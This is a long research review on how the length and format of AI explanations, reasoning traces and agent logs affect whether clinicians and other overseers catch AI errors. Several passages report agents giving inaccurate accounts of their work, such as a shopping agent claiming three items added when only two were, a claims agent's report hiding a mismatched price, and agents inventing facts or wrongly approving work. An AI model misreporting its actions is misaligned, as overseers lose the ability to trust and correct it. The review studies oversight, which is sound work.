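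In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured clinicians' accuracy without AI and tested whether an explanation helps. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

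Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without any AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time, as Jabbour and colleagues report. Healthcare Dive gives the changes from that level:

| Help | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | about −9 |

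The explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet they contained evidence of the fault. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Like the visible weights in the flat-price experiments, these explanations revealed a fault, but most people did not use it to correct the answer. That counts against the completeness hypothesis. However, a highlighted area shows only where the model responded to something, not what it responded to. A clinician who sees a mark over a bone still has to guess that the model is responding to bone density, and then work out that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia. A sentence explaining this might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

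The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues compared giving an explanation with giving none, and so did two others with similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, they were right 88.5% of the time, but this further difference was not statistically significant. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a later X-ray experiment by Gaube's team. Marks on the image made 117 internal medicine and emergency doctors more accurate, but had no clear benefit for 106 radiologists.

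A local explanation covers a single case, for instance by marking the suspicious area on an X-ray, while a global one describes how the system works in general. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies. Local explanations improved performance more than global ones in one study and led to more agreement with the AI in another. But in three of the studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

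### Doses with no agreed right answer

For many medical decisions, researchers have no correct answer to judge clinicians against. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied one such decision, how to treat sepsis in intensive care, in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 doctors to each choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients.

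Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no help, seeing what other doctors had prescribed, seeing an AI's suggested doses, and seeing those doses with an explanation. The explanation was a simple account of which patient measurements had most influenced the AI's suggestion. This comparison again tests the effect of having an explanation, not the effect of its length.

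| | AI's doses alone | AI's doses with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in fluid dose | 90 ml per hour | 85 ml per hour |
| Average change in vasopressor dose | 0.05 mcg per kg per minute | 0.05 mcg per kg per minute |
| Time per patient | 79 seconds | 83 seconds |

The changes are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. The AI's doses clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation did not influence them further or significantly change how long they took. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the doses alone may have persuaded most doctors, or that doctors facing many demanding decisions soon settled into a habit of using or ignoring the explanations.

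Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were a poor guide to the explanations' effect. The average rating was about 2 out of 5, and doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the AI's explained doses more closely.

Some doctors also commented that the measurements the AI relied on made no physiological sense. The AI could have been wrong, or it could have found a real pattern that doctors don't know about, and the explanation gives no way to tell which. The experiment couldn't settle this either, because there was no agreed right dose, so it shows how much advice changes doctors' decisions but not whether they catch errors.

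### A language model's diagnosis in three formats

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on length. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to diagnose each case in their own words. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, each in a different format. The short format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list format gave five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a brief reason for each. The reasoning format went through the case step by step and ended with one diagnosis.

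| | Short | List of five | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Model's diagnosis right (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning was clearly more accurate than the group without AI.

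The errors were the model's own rather than planted, which makes them realistic but also means that the groups faced different ones. The model was wrong on five cases in the short format, seven in the list format and four in the reasoning format.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list but not with the short format. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw a short answer (28% of the time overall) or three times as much text with the reasoning spelled out (30%). The reasoning group did better than the short group because the model gave it more right answers and its members followed right answers more often. The reasoning seems to have reduced underreliance without much changing overreliance.

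Even that benefit is uncertain. The reasoning format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 89.6% with the short format, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference. Those excluded cases are also the hardest to interpret, because the formats differed in correctness as well as in style of explanation.

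The list and the reasoning were about equally long, but radiologists followed wrong advice at least twice as often with the list, so length can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that five named options look exhaustive, so people stop thinking of others. They cite older research on fault trees (branching diagrams of possible causes), which found that people often fail to notice missing branches.

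Participants in Bussone and colleagues' study had asked for alternative diagnoses, but the format that supplied them did worst in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Asking clinicians what they want may therefore be a poor way to design explanations. However, one of Bussone and colleagues' participants had asked to see which findings counted against an alternative, and the list in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment gave only a short justification for each one. A list that gave evidence for and against each diagnosis would be even longer, but it could let doctors rule some out.

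### Notes and messages that clinicians must check

AI systems also draft clinical notes and replies to patients. The clinician has to correct these drafts, which usually means checking them against a conversation or a medical record.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, as Williams argued about missing precedents in legal drafts. In a simulation, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft note. In another comparison, the software took about a minute to produce a first draft from a 15-minute consultation.

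The errors reviewers miss are harder to count. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to help write 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias. They also scored how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. Such ratings are a practical way to monitor a system, but physicians can report only the errors they notice. If a physician overlooks an omitted allergy both while editing and while rating, the note counts as correct.

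Researchers could avoid this by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many errors clinicians find, how many they fix correctly, and how much correct text they spoil. They could then vary the help clinicians get. One group might receive the note alone, another a link from each sentence to the matching part of the recording, and a third a list of topics from the conversation that the note leaves out. The links would help with invented content but not with omissions, since an omitted topic has no sentence to link from.

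Edits are an imperfect substitute for such a test, because a clinician might shorten a wordy paragraph without correcting an error, or send a wrong dose unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real use, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that their workload had fallen.

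The quality of the writing is little help in finding mistakes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison in which 49 healthcare professionals evaluated replies by doctors and by GPT-3.5. The model's replies scored higher for empathy and readability but not for accuracy, so a reader who judges a draft by how well it reads would trust it too much.

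Few studies measure the effort of checking. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, including 11 on documentation or other administrative work. In all 11, a person had to review and sign off on the AI's output, but only three measured efficiency objectively, for example by timing the work.

### What explanations do overall

The reviews confirm that explanations have mixed effects on clinicians. Jackson and colleagues could compare performance with and without explanations in 13 studies. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or with how an AI communicates uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy, while 22,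 including some of the same studies, found that some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance.

Jackson and colleagues attribute the mixed results to trust. Explanations often make clinicians more willing to accept advice, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. But in two studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, as they should.

This fits Bussone and colleagues' idea that fuller reasons move errors from underreliance to overreliance, but doesn't confirm it. Jackson and colleagues compare explanations by presence and type, but not by length. They also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, such as the dizziness experiment. Only two of their 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

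### Time pressure, expertise and unequal harms

Most of these experiments gave people more time than a busy clinic would. Bussone and colleagues' sessions covered at most eight patients in about an hour and a half, and Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit. When time is short, clinicians may not read the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with physicians and pharmacists who skipped explanations that delayed a decision or seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant. In a related study of 41 practitioners who prescribed chemotherapy, explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones.

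Time pressure also makes accepting advice unchecked more attractive. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone, but with an AI they were as accurate as clinicians without the limit. This helps when the AI is right, but people who rely on it to save time have less opportunity to find its errors.

A shorter explanation should help most under these conditions, if it still directs the clinician to the evidence. Clinicians can often get such evidence by opening the scan, questioning the patient again or repeating an examination. Some of the X-rays in *Do as AI say* showed a broken rib or a small collapse at the top of the lung that participants could have found by magnifying the image or changing its contrast. A note such as "check the top of the lung" takes a second or two to read and leaves the judgement to the doctor.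 As with the warning about unusual flats, though, someone or something has to know where the doctor should look.

Different explanations also help people catch different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study based partly on interviews with radiologists, compared three ways to explain how an AI had judged the spread of a cancer. One let radiologists check individual lesions, but not how the AI got from the lesions to a stage. Another followed clinical reasoning and explained the most, which made the system more transparent but took more mental effort. A radiologist who had only the first explanation could catch a mislabelled lesion but miss an error in the staging rule.

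How much explanation a clinician can use also depends on their expertise. Two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. Non-experts did much worse in a skin-disease study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, where only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with an AI's wrong advice. Explanations don't reliably make up for this difference in expertise. In another study in the review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's confidence in its answer was low.

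Expertise varies between cases as well as between people. Spitzer and colleagues chose scans from several branches of radiology, and a fifth of their cases needed more than textbook knowledge. A specialist in abdominal scans may need only a diagnosis and a marked area for a liver scan, but the full reasoning for a brain scan. That reasoning helps the specialist catch an error only if they know enough about brains to recognise a bad step.

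Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice can do very different amounts of harm. In one of Bussone and colleagues' cases, the program wrongly suggested poor blood flow to the brain for a man who became dizzy when he rolled over in bed. A doctor who accepts this may send him for urgent tests he doesn't need, but rejecting the same suggestion when it is right may leave a patient at risk of a stroke.

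The balance also depends on how often the system is wrong. Half of the diagnoses in that experiment were wrong, which is far more than anyone would tolerate in a clinic. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and that clinicians make mistakes at the rates of the seven participants, which are too uncertain to be more than an illustration:

| Per 100 patients | Fuller reasons | Sparser reasons |
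|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Right diagnoses rejected | 6.9 | 22.5 |

The sparser reasons would prevent clinicians from accepting one or two errors, but would also lead them to reject good advice about 16 more times. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the accepted errors could kill someone and a rejection only leads to another test, but it is a bad one if the clinician who rejects the right diagnosis goes on to treat the patient for something else.

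## Language model answers: explanation length, summaries and reasoning formats

Spitzer and colleagues showed radiologists three formats that differed in length, structure and how often the diagnosis was right, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Experiments with general readers come closer to separating the effect of length from that of structure. Nearly all measure detection by asking people whether an answer is right. A few also ask people to point to the faulty step, but hardly any test whether people can supply a better answer.

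### Longer explanations make people more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Participants read a multiple-choice exam question or a trivia question, then an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

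For 179 of these people, the explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had no word limit and had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones (24 to 34 words), the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible. The shortest had about nine words and gave the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", but no reason.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. To test whether the extra text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5 and perfect judgement a score of 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical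 analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

This supports short answers, but only because the long ones took more time to read without helping people spot errors. No one in the experiment was good at spotting errors in answers of any length.

The phrase about certainty had a much larger effect on people's confidence. The researchers simulated an honest model by keeping only the ratings people gave when the phrase matched the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the models' ordinary explanations did.

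But the participants' answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the experiments with GPT-3.5, people were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. When people overruled either of the two models used for these questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. People can learn from a few words that an answer is doubtful, but they still can't correct it if they don't know the subject.

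The effect of length on acceptance seems to level off quickly. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) showed people an AI's route recommendation with an explanation of 50, 100, 300 or 1,000 Japanese characters. People accepted the recommendation more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ between 100, 300 and 1,000. The researchers estimate that 100 characters correspond to about 50 English words. This fits the results of Steyvers and colleagues, whose short explanations were typically under 50 words and long ones over 50.

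However, length did not affect how much people said they trusted the AI. The choice of route was also a matter of taste, so accepting more recommendations did not mean making more mistakes.

### Is a medium length best?

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that people catch the most errors in answers of medium length. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and asked them whether each response was correct. Eight responses were correct and seven had a planted error.

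In one problem, a statement describes free speech as essential to a modern democracy, and the question is whether this assumes that free speech hasn't always been important. In its analysis, the model points out that the statement is only about the present, and it concludes that the assumption isn't necessary. To plant an error in such a response, the researchers changed only the conclusion, so that it no longer matched the analysis.

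They sorted the responses into three groups by word count. These are the estimated chances that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model's response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The evidence that medium-length responses are better at exposing errors is weak, even though the difference looks large and the researchers had predicted it. The seven wrong responses were spread over three groups, so each group had only two or three, and each problem had a response of only one length. One medium response with an unusually obvious contradiction could have produced much of the difference. The statistical model allowed for some problems being harder than others, but with so few problems it can't reliably separate the effect of length from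 the effect of the problem. The confidence intervals for wrong responses also overlap, and even the best figure, 54%, is barely above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The planted errors also limit the result. Because they were always in the conclusion, people could find them by comparing the last line with the text above it. Some participants noticed this, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". A false premise or a skipped step in the middle of the analysis might be easier to find in a longer text, where more of the reasoning is visible, but the experiment did not test that.

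The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the long ones were short by current standards. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents answer legal questions, the experts' reference answers average 536 words, and the wordiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, background and legal points that nobody disputed. Models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, but this seems to reflect the models' ability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with only about 990 words. A lawyer can't use any of the experiments on length to decide whether to ask for 500 words or 2,000.

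Friedman and colleagues propose a better experiment that would present the same content in about 50, 100 and 150 words. If the researchers also assigned the lengths at random and recorded reading time, they could see whether people who did better had simply spent longer reading.

### Adding sources to an explanation

Adding links that let people check an answer also makes it longer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared such links with explanations. In its main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

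| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time on questions Theta got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 86 seconds |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. For example, many people may already believe that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Some of the apparent overreliance on Theta is therefore people's own mistaken belief, so the changes from the first row are more informative than the acceptance rates themselves.

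Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources made people accept more of the errors. It also made them accept more right answers, so accuracy over all questions was about the same (53% with sources alone and 52% with both). The shorter version, with sources alone, was better for an overseer whose main job is to catch errors.

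Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When sources were available, people opened at least one only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they didn't.

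An earlier part of the study suggests that asking the model for more explanation does not replace checking its answers. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as requests to explain step by step or to cite sources. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the mistake. A careful explanation of the doubling would not have shown that the board size was wrong.

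### Contradictions that readers can see

Sometimes an explanation contains evidence that the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People accepted the answers with contradictory explanations 70% of the time and those with consistent ones 83% of the time. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions, and something else about the three could explain part of the gap. Still, the example shows a risk in shortening explanations, because cutting the population figures would have removed the only sign of the error. The fuller text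 had a limited benefit, though, since most people accepted the contradictory answers anyway.

Visible mistakes can also make people reject a right answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, with either correct or flawed reasoning. In their example, the answer correctly says that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning starts by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Rejecting a right answer like this one was underreliance, which is a mistake if an overseer only has to approve the answer. An overseer who also has to approve the reasoning is right to object.

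A single sentence about certainty had at least as much influence. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a confident statement and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt, although both statements were unrelated to whether the reasoning was correct.

Sun and colleagues also showed the reasoning to some participants at once, to others after a short delay, and to others only if they clicked a button. This made no significant difference to how often people accepted the answer. Hiding the reasoning until someone asks for it may save space without changing decisions, but the reasoning in this experiment was only a few sentences long. Several participants asked for a summary with the full version available, and this format should matter more for records of what an agent did over many steps.

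Explanations help more when readers can check them against the question. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a 2026 experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. They accepted 89% of its right answers. They overruled only 47.5% of its wrong ones, but that was a higher share than with any other kind of help. An LSAT question normally contains all the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each claim in the explanation against the text, whereas Theta's readers had to know a fact or look it up. That probably explains much of the difference.

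### Full traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Many language models produce a reasoning trace, the written steps that come before the answer. Some products show users the full trace and others only a summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares full traces and summaries with explanations that a model wrote after the answer was fixed.

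They recruited 125 high school graduates and showed them problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each group:

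| Shown with the answer | Length limit | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations people found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60% | 54% | – |
| Full trace | None | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 250 words | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 250 words | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 250 words each | 68% | 47% | 72% |

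Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own figures don't support "only". People with summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. People with full traces and people with two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of answers correctly overall. The researchers also state that traces increased false trust, defined in their paper as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was 47% for people who saw no explanation and lower in every other group, including 42% for people with traces.

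The differences are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54% and 47% comes from about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

#### One side or two

When people saw two-sided explanations, which argued both for and against the answer, they accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often than with one-sided explanations, and right answers 6 points less often. If the effect is real, the arguments against helped people tell wrong answers from right ones and didn't just make them more suspicious of every answer. The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long, so more text may have reduced overreliance here. The added text gave reasons to disagree, whereas the fuller lists that Bussone and colleagues gave clinicians contained only reasons to agree.

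The arguments against the answers were not very good, though. The researchers asked a model why an answer might be wrong without telling it whether the answer was wrong. For an integral that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, the model listed mistakes someone could have made, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor of one half, but none of them was in the solution. A reader who couldn't do the integral would have no way to tell that these were only possibilities. Objections to a specific step in the solution might help more, or mislead more if they were wrong.

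The effect of two-sided explanations also seemed to depend on how much people knew. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, they correctly judged 64% of answers with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could solve immediately, the figures were 62% and 80%. The second comparison rests on few judgements, but it makes sense that invented doubts would mostly harm people who already know the answer.

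#### Helpful to whom?

People rated the one-sided argument highest for helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and the full trace lowest. The trace at least came from DeepSeek R1, the model that gave the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided argument after being told to explain why the answer was correct, so it wasn't a sound account of how R1 had reached that answer.

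People were less critical of answers when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. This isn't a reason for designers to write unhelpful traces, because a confused trace may simply be a sign that the model had difficulty with the problem. A summary that leaves out the confusion could remove that sign. Participants found summaries helpful somewhat more often than full traces.

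### Which format do people prefer?

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six reasoning formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 answered 140 arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, and the researchers kept the 27 that it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning traces. Participants had to pick the step with the error, or say that there was none or that they couldn't tell.

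| Format | People who preferred it | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Trace chosen by majority vote among five | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

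People located errors best and raised the fewest false alarms with the plain trace. They did much worse on both with the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution. A false alarm wastes the overseer's time, and if it leads to an edit, it may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

People's preferences and performance did differ, but by less than it appears. The most popular format beat the plain trace by only 13 votes to 11. People also rated the plain trace the easiest to understand and said they would rely on it most, so their answers to specific questions were a better guide to performance than their overall favourite. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, 13 people chose the series of smaller problems and 10 chose the plain trace. Both answers were close to right, since people located over 90% of the errors with either format. But they overlooked that the smaller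 problems also led them to see errors that weren't there.

Each person judged each format for errors only once, so the false-alarm rates depend on very few people. The percentages for the plain trace and the smaller problems are consistent with two false alarms in 26 judgments and five in 24. The gap between the plain trace and the plan in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously. Comparisons with the last two formats in the table are less fair because the researchers planted errors in factual questions only for those two.

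Length could explain some of the results. The traces averaged about four steps, so a person who picked a step at random would find the error about a quarter of the time. With 40 steps, even a plain trace might be hard to search. Lim and colleagues also didn't give the formats equal lengths. Stating a plan and then repeating it in the solution takes more text for the same reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people did worse because of the structure or the extra text.

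More structure made the outline of the reasoning easier to see. People noticed a change of approach most often with the general template (64% of the time, compared with 58% for the plain trace). But they agreed less about which step led most directly to the answer. To check a result, people need to know which steps it depends on, and headings alone don't show that.

#### The same reasoning in a better layout

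A preferred format can also be the most effective one. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people solutions to grade-school maths problems, most of them with a planted error. Each participant checked ten solutions in one format and had to identify the faulty step. All the formats contained the same reasoning, with four to seven steps:

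| Format | Errors detected | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People were fastest and most accurate with the diagram, and liked it best. All three new formats kept the problem in view beside the solution, added a short summary of the key numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. They put slightly more information on the screen than the ordinary text did, but people checked the solution faster. Of these experiments, this is the clearest case of making a solution easier to check without shortening the explanation.

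The results provide little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers drew the solutions from a pool of 450 wrong ones and only 50 right ones. If participants saw the same mix, someone who called every solution wrong would have been right nine times in ten, though they would still have had to name the wrong step. An overseer who mostly sees correct work needs a format that also helps them avoid marking it as wrong.

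Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning was displayed, while the formats Lim and colleagues compared also differed in what the model wrote. That may be why preference was a better guide in one experiment than in the other. People can feel whether a layout makes it easier to compare two numbers, but without feedback they can't know how many errors they have missed or imagined. The LSAT explanations had the best results and the highest ratings for clarity and trust, so high ratings are not in themselves a warning sign.

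### When the reader is a program

Programs can also check explanations, for example when one language model reads another's reasoning. Longer reasoning can help the checker detect errors, because each extra step is another place where a mistake may show, and reading it takes computing time rather than a person's attention. Results for programs may not apply to people, who skim long texts and may take length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well models and people could tell right answers from wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' scores did not depend on reading an explanation, so they are not evidence that length helps programs. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling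 right from wrong, so a trace long enough to help an automated checker could still mislead the person who has to approve the answer.

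## Records of what an agent did: full logs, summaries and detail on demand

The explanation of a single answer is rarely longer than a page or two. But an AI agent may take dozens of actions to complete a task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. In half of the sessions, the agent took at least 59 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. At ten seconds per action, an overseer would need almost ten minutes to check 59 actions.

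Coding agents leave up to three records. The agent writes a plan for what it will do and a report, which is its final message about what it did. The software that runs the agent automatically logs each action it took. Users often see a mixture of these records. For example, Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, displays its plan, a sentence about each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

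Suppose the gas company lets an agent settle small damage claims, and the agent takes up the message about the broken gate. Part of its log might look like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Search the repair price list for "gate" | No match |
| 32 | Search the repair price list for "fence panel" | £85 |
| 33 | Enter £85 in the claim form | Saved |
| 34 | Send the offer to the customer | Sent |

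The agent then reports, "I looked up the repair cost, completed the claim form and offered the customer £85." The report doesn't show that £85 is the price of a fence panel. The log does, but the overseer has to find the two lines that show it among dozens.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. This is a good reason to keep the full log, though it doesn't show that a person would have noticed the evidence.

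The part of a log that a person should read is also hard to predict. In 44 of the runs, an agent had checked the work and wrongly approved it. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs and an invented fact in another 16. In the rest, an agent had misread something, passed on corrupted information or started from a faulty brief.

Some faults come from the user. In two of the five test tasks in *From Review to Reuse*, a 2026 study of how people review agents' work, the mistake was in the prompt. One of these prompts told the agent to summarise the irrelevant news articles and file away the relevant ones. An overseer who compares the log only with the prompt will find nothing wrong.

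### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once with the full display. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

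Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed and asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them.

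People did better on the other tasks. Five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetisers went wrong, as did one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Even a complete record can mislead people when the agent writes part of it incorrectly.

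Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and several focused on the final result. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study shows that people miss errors when they have the full log, but without a comparison group it can't show that a shorter record would have helped.

### Three ways to shorten the log

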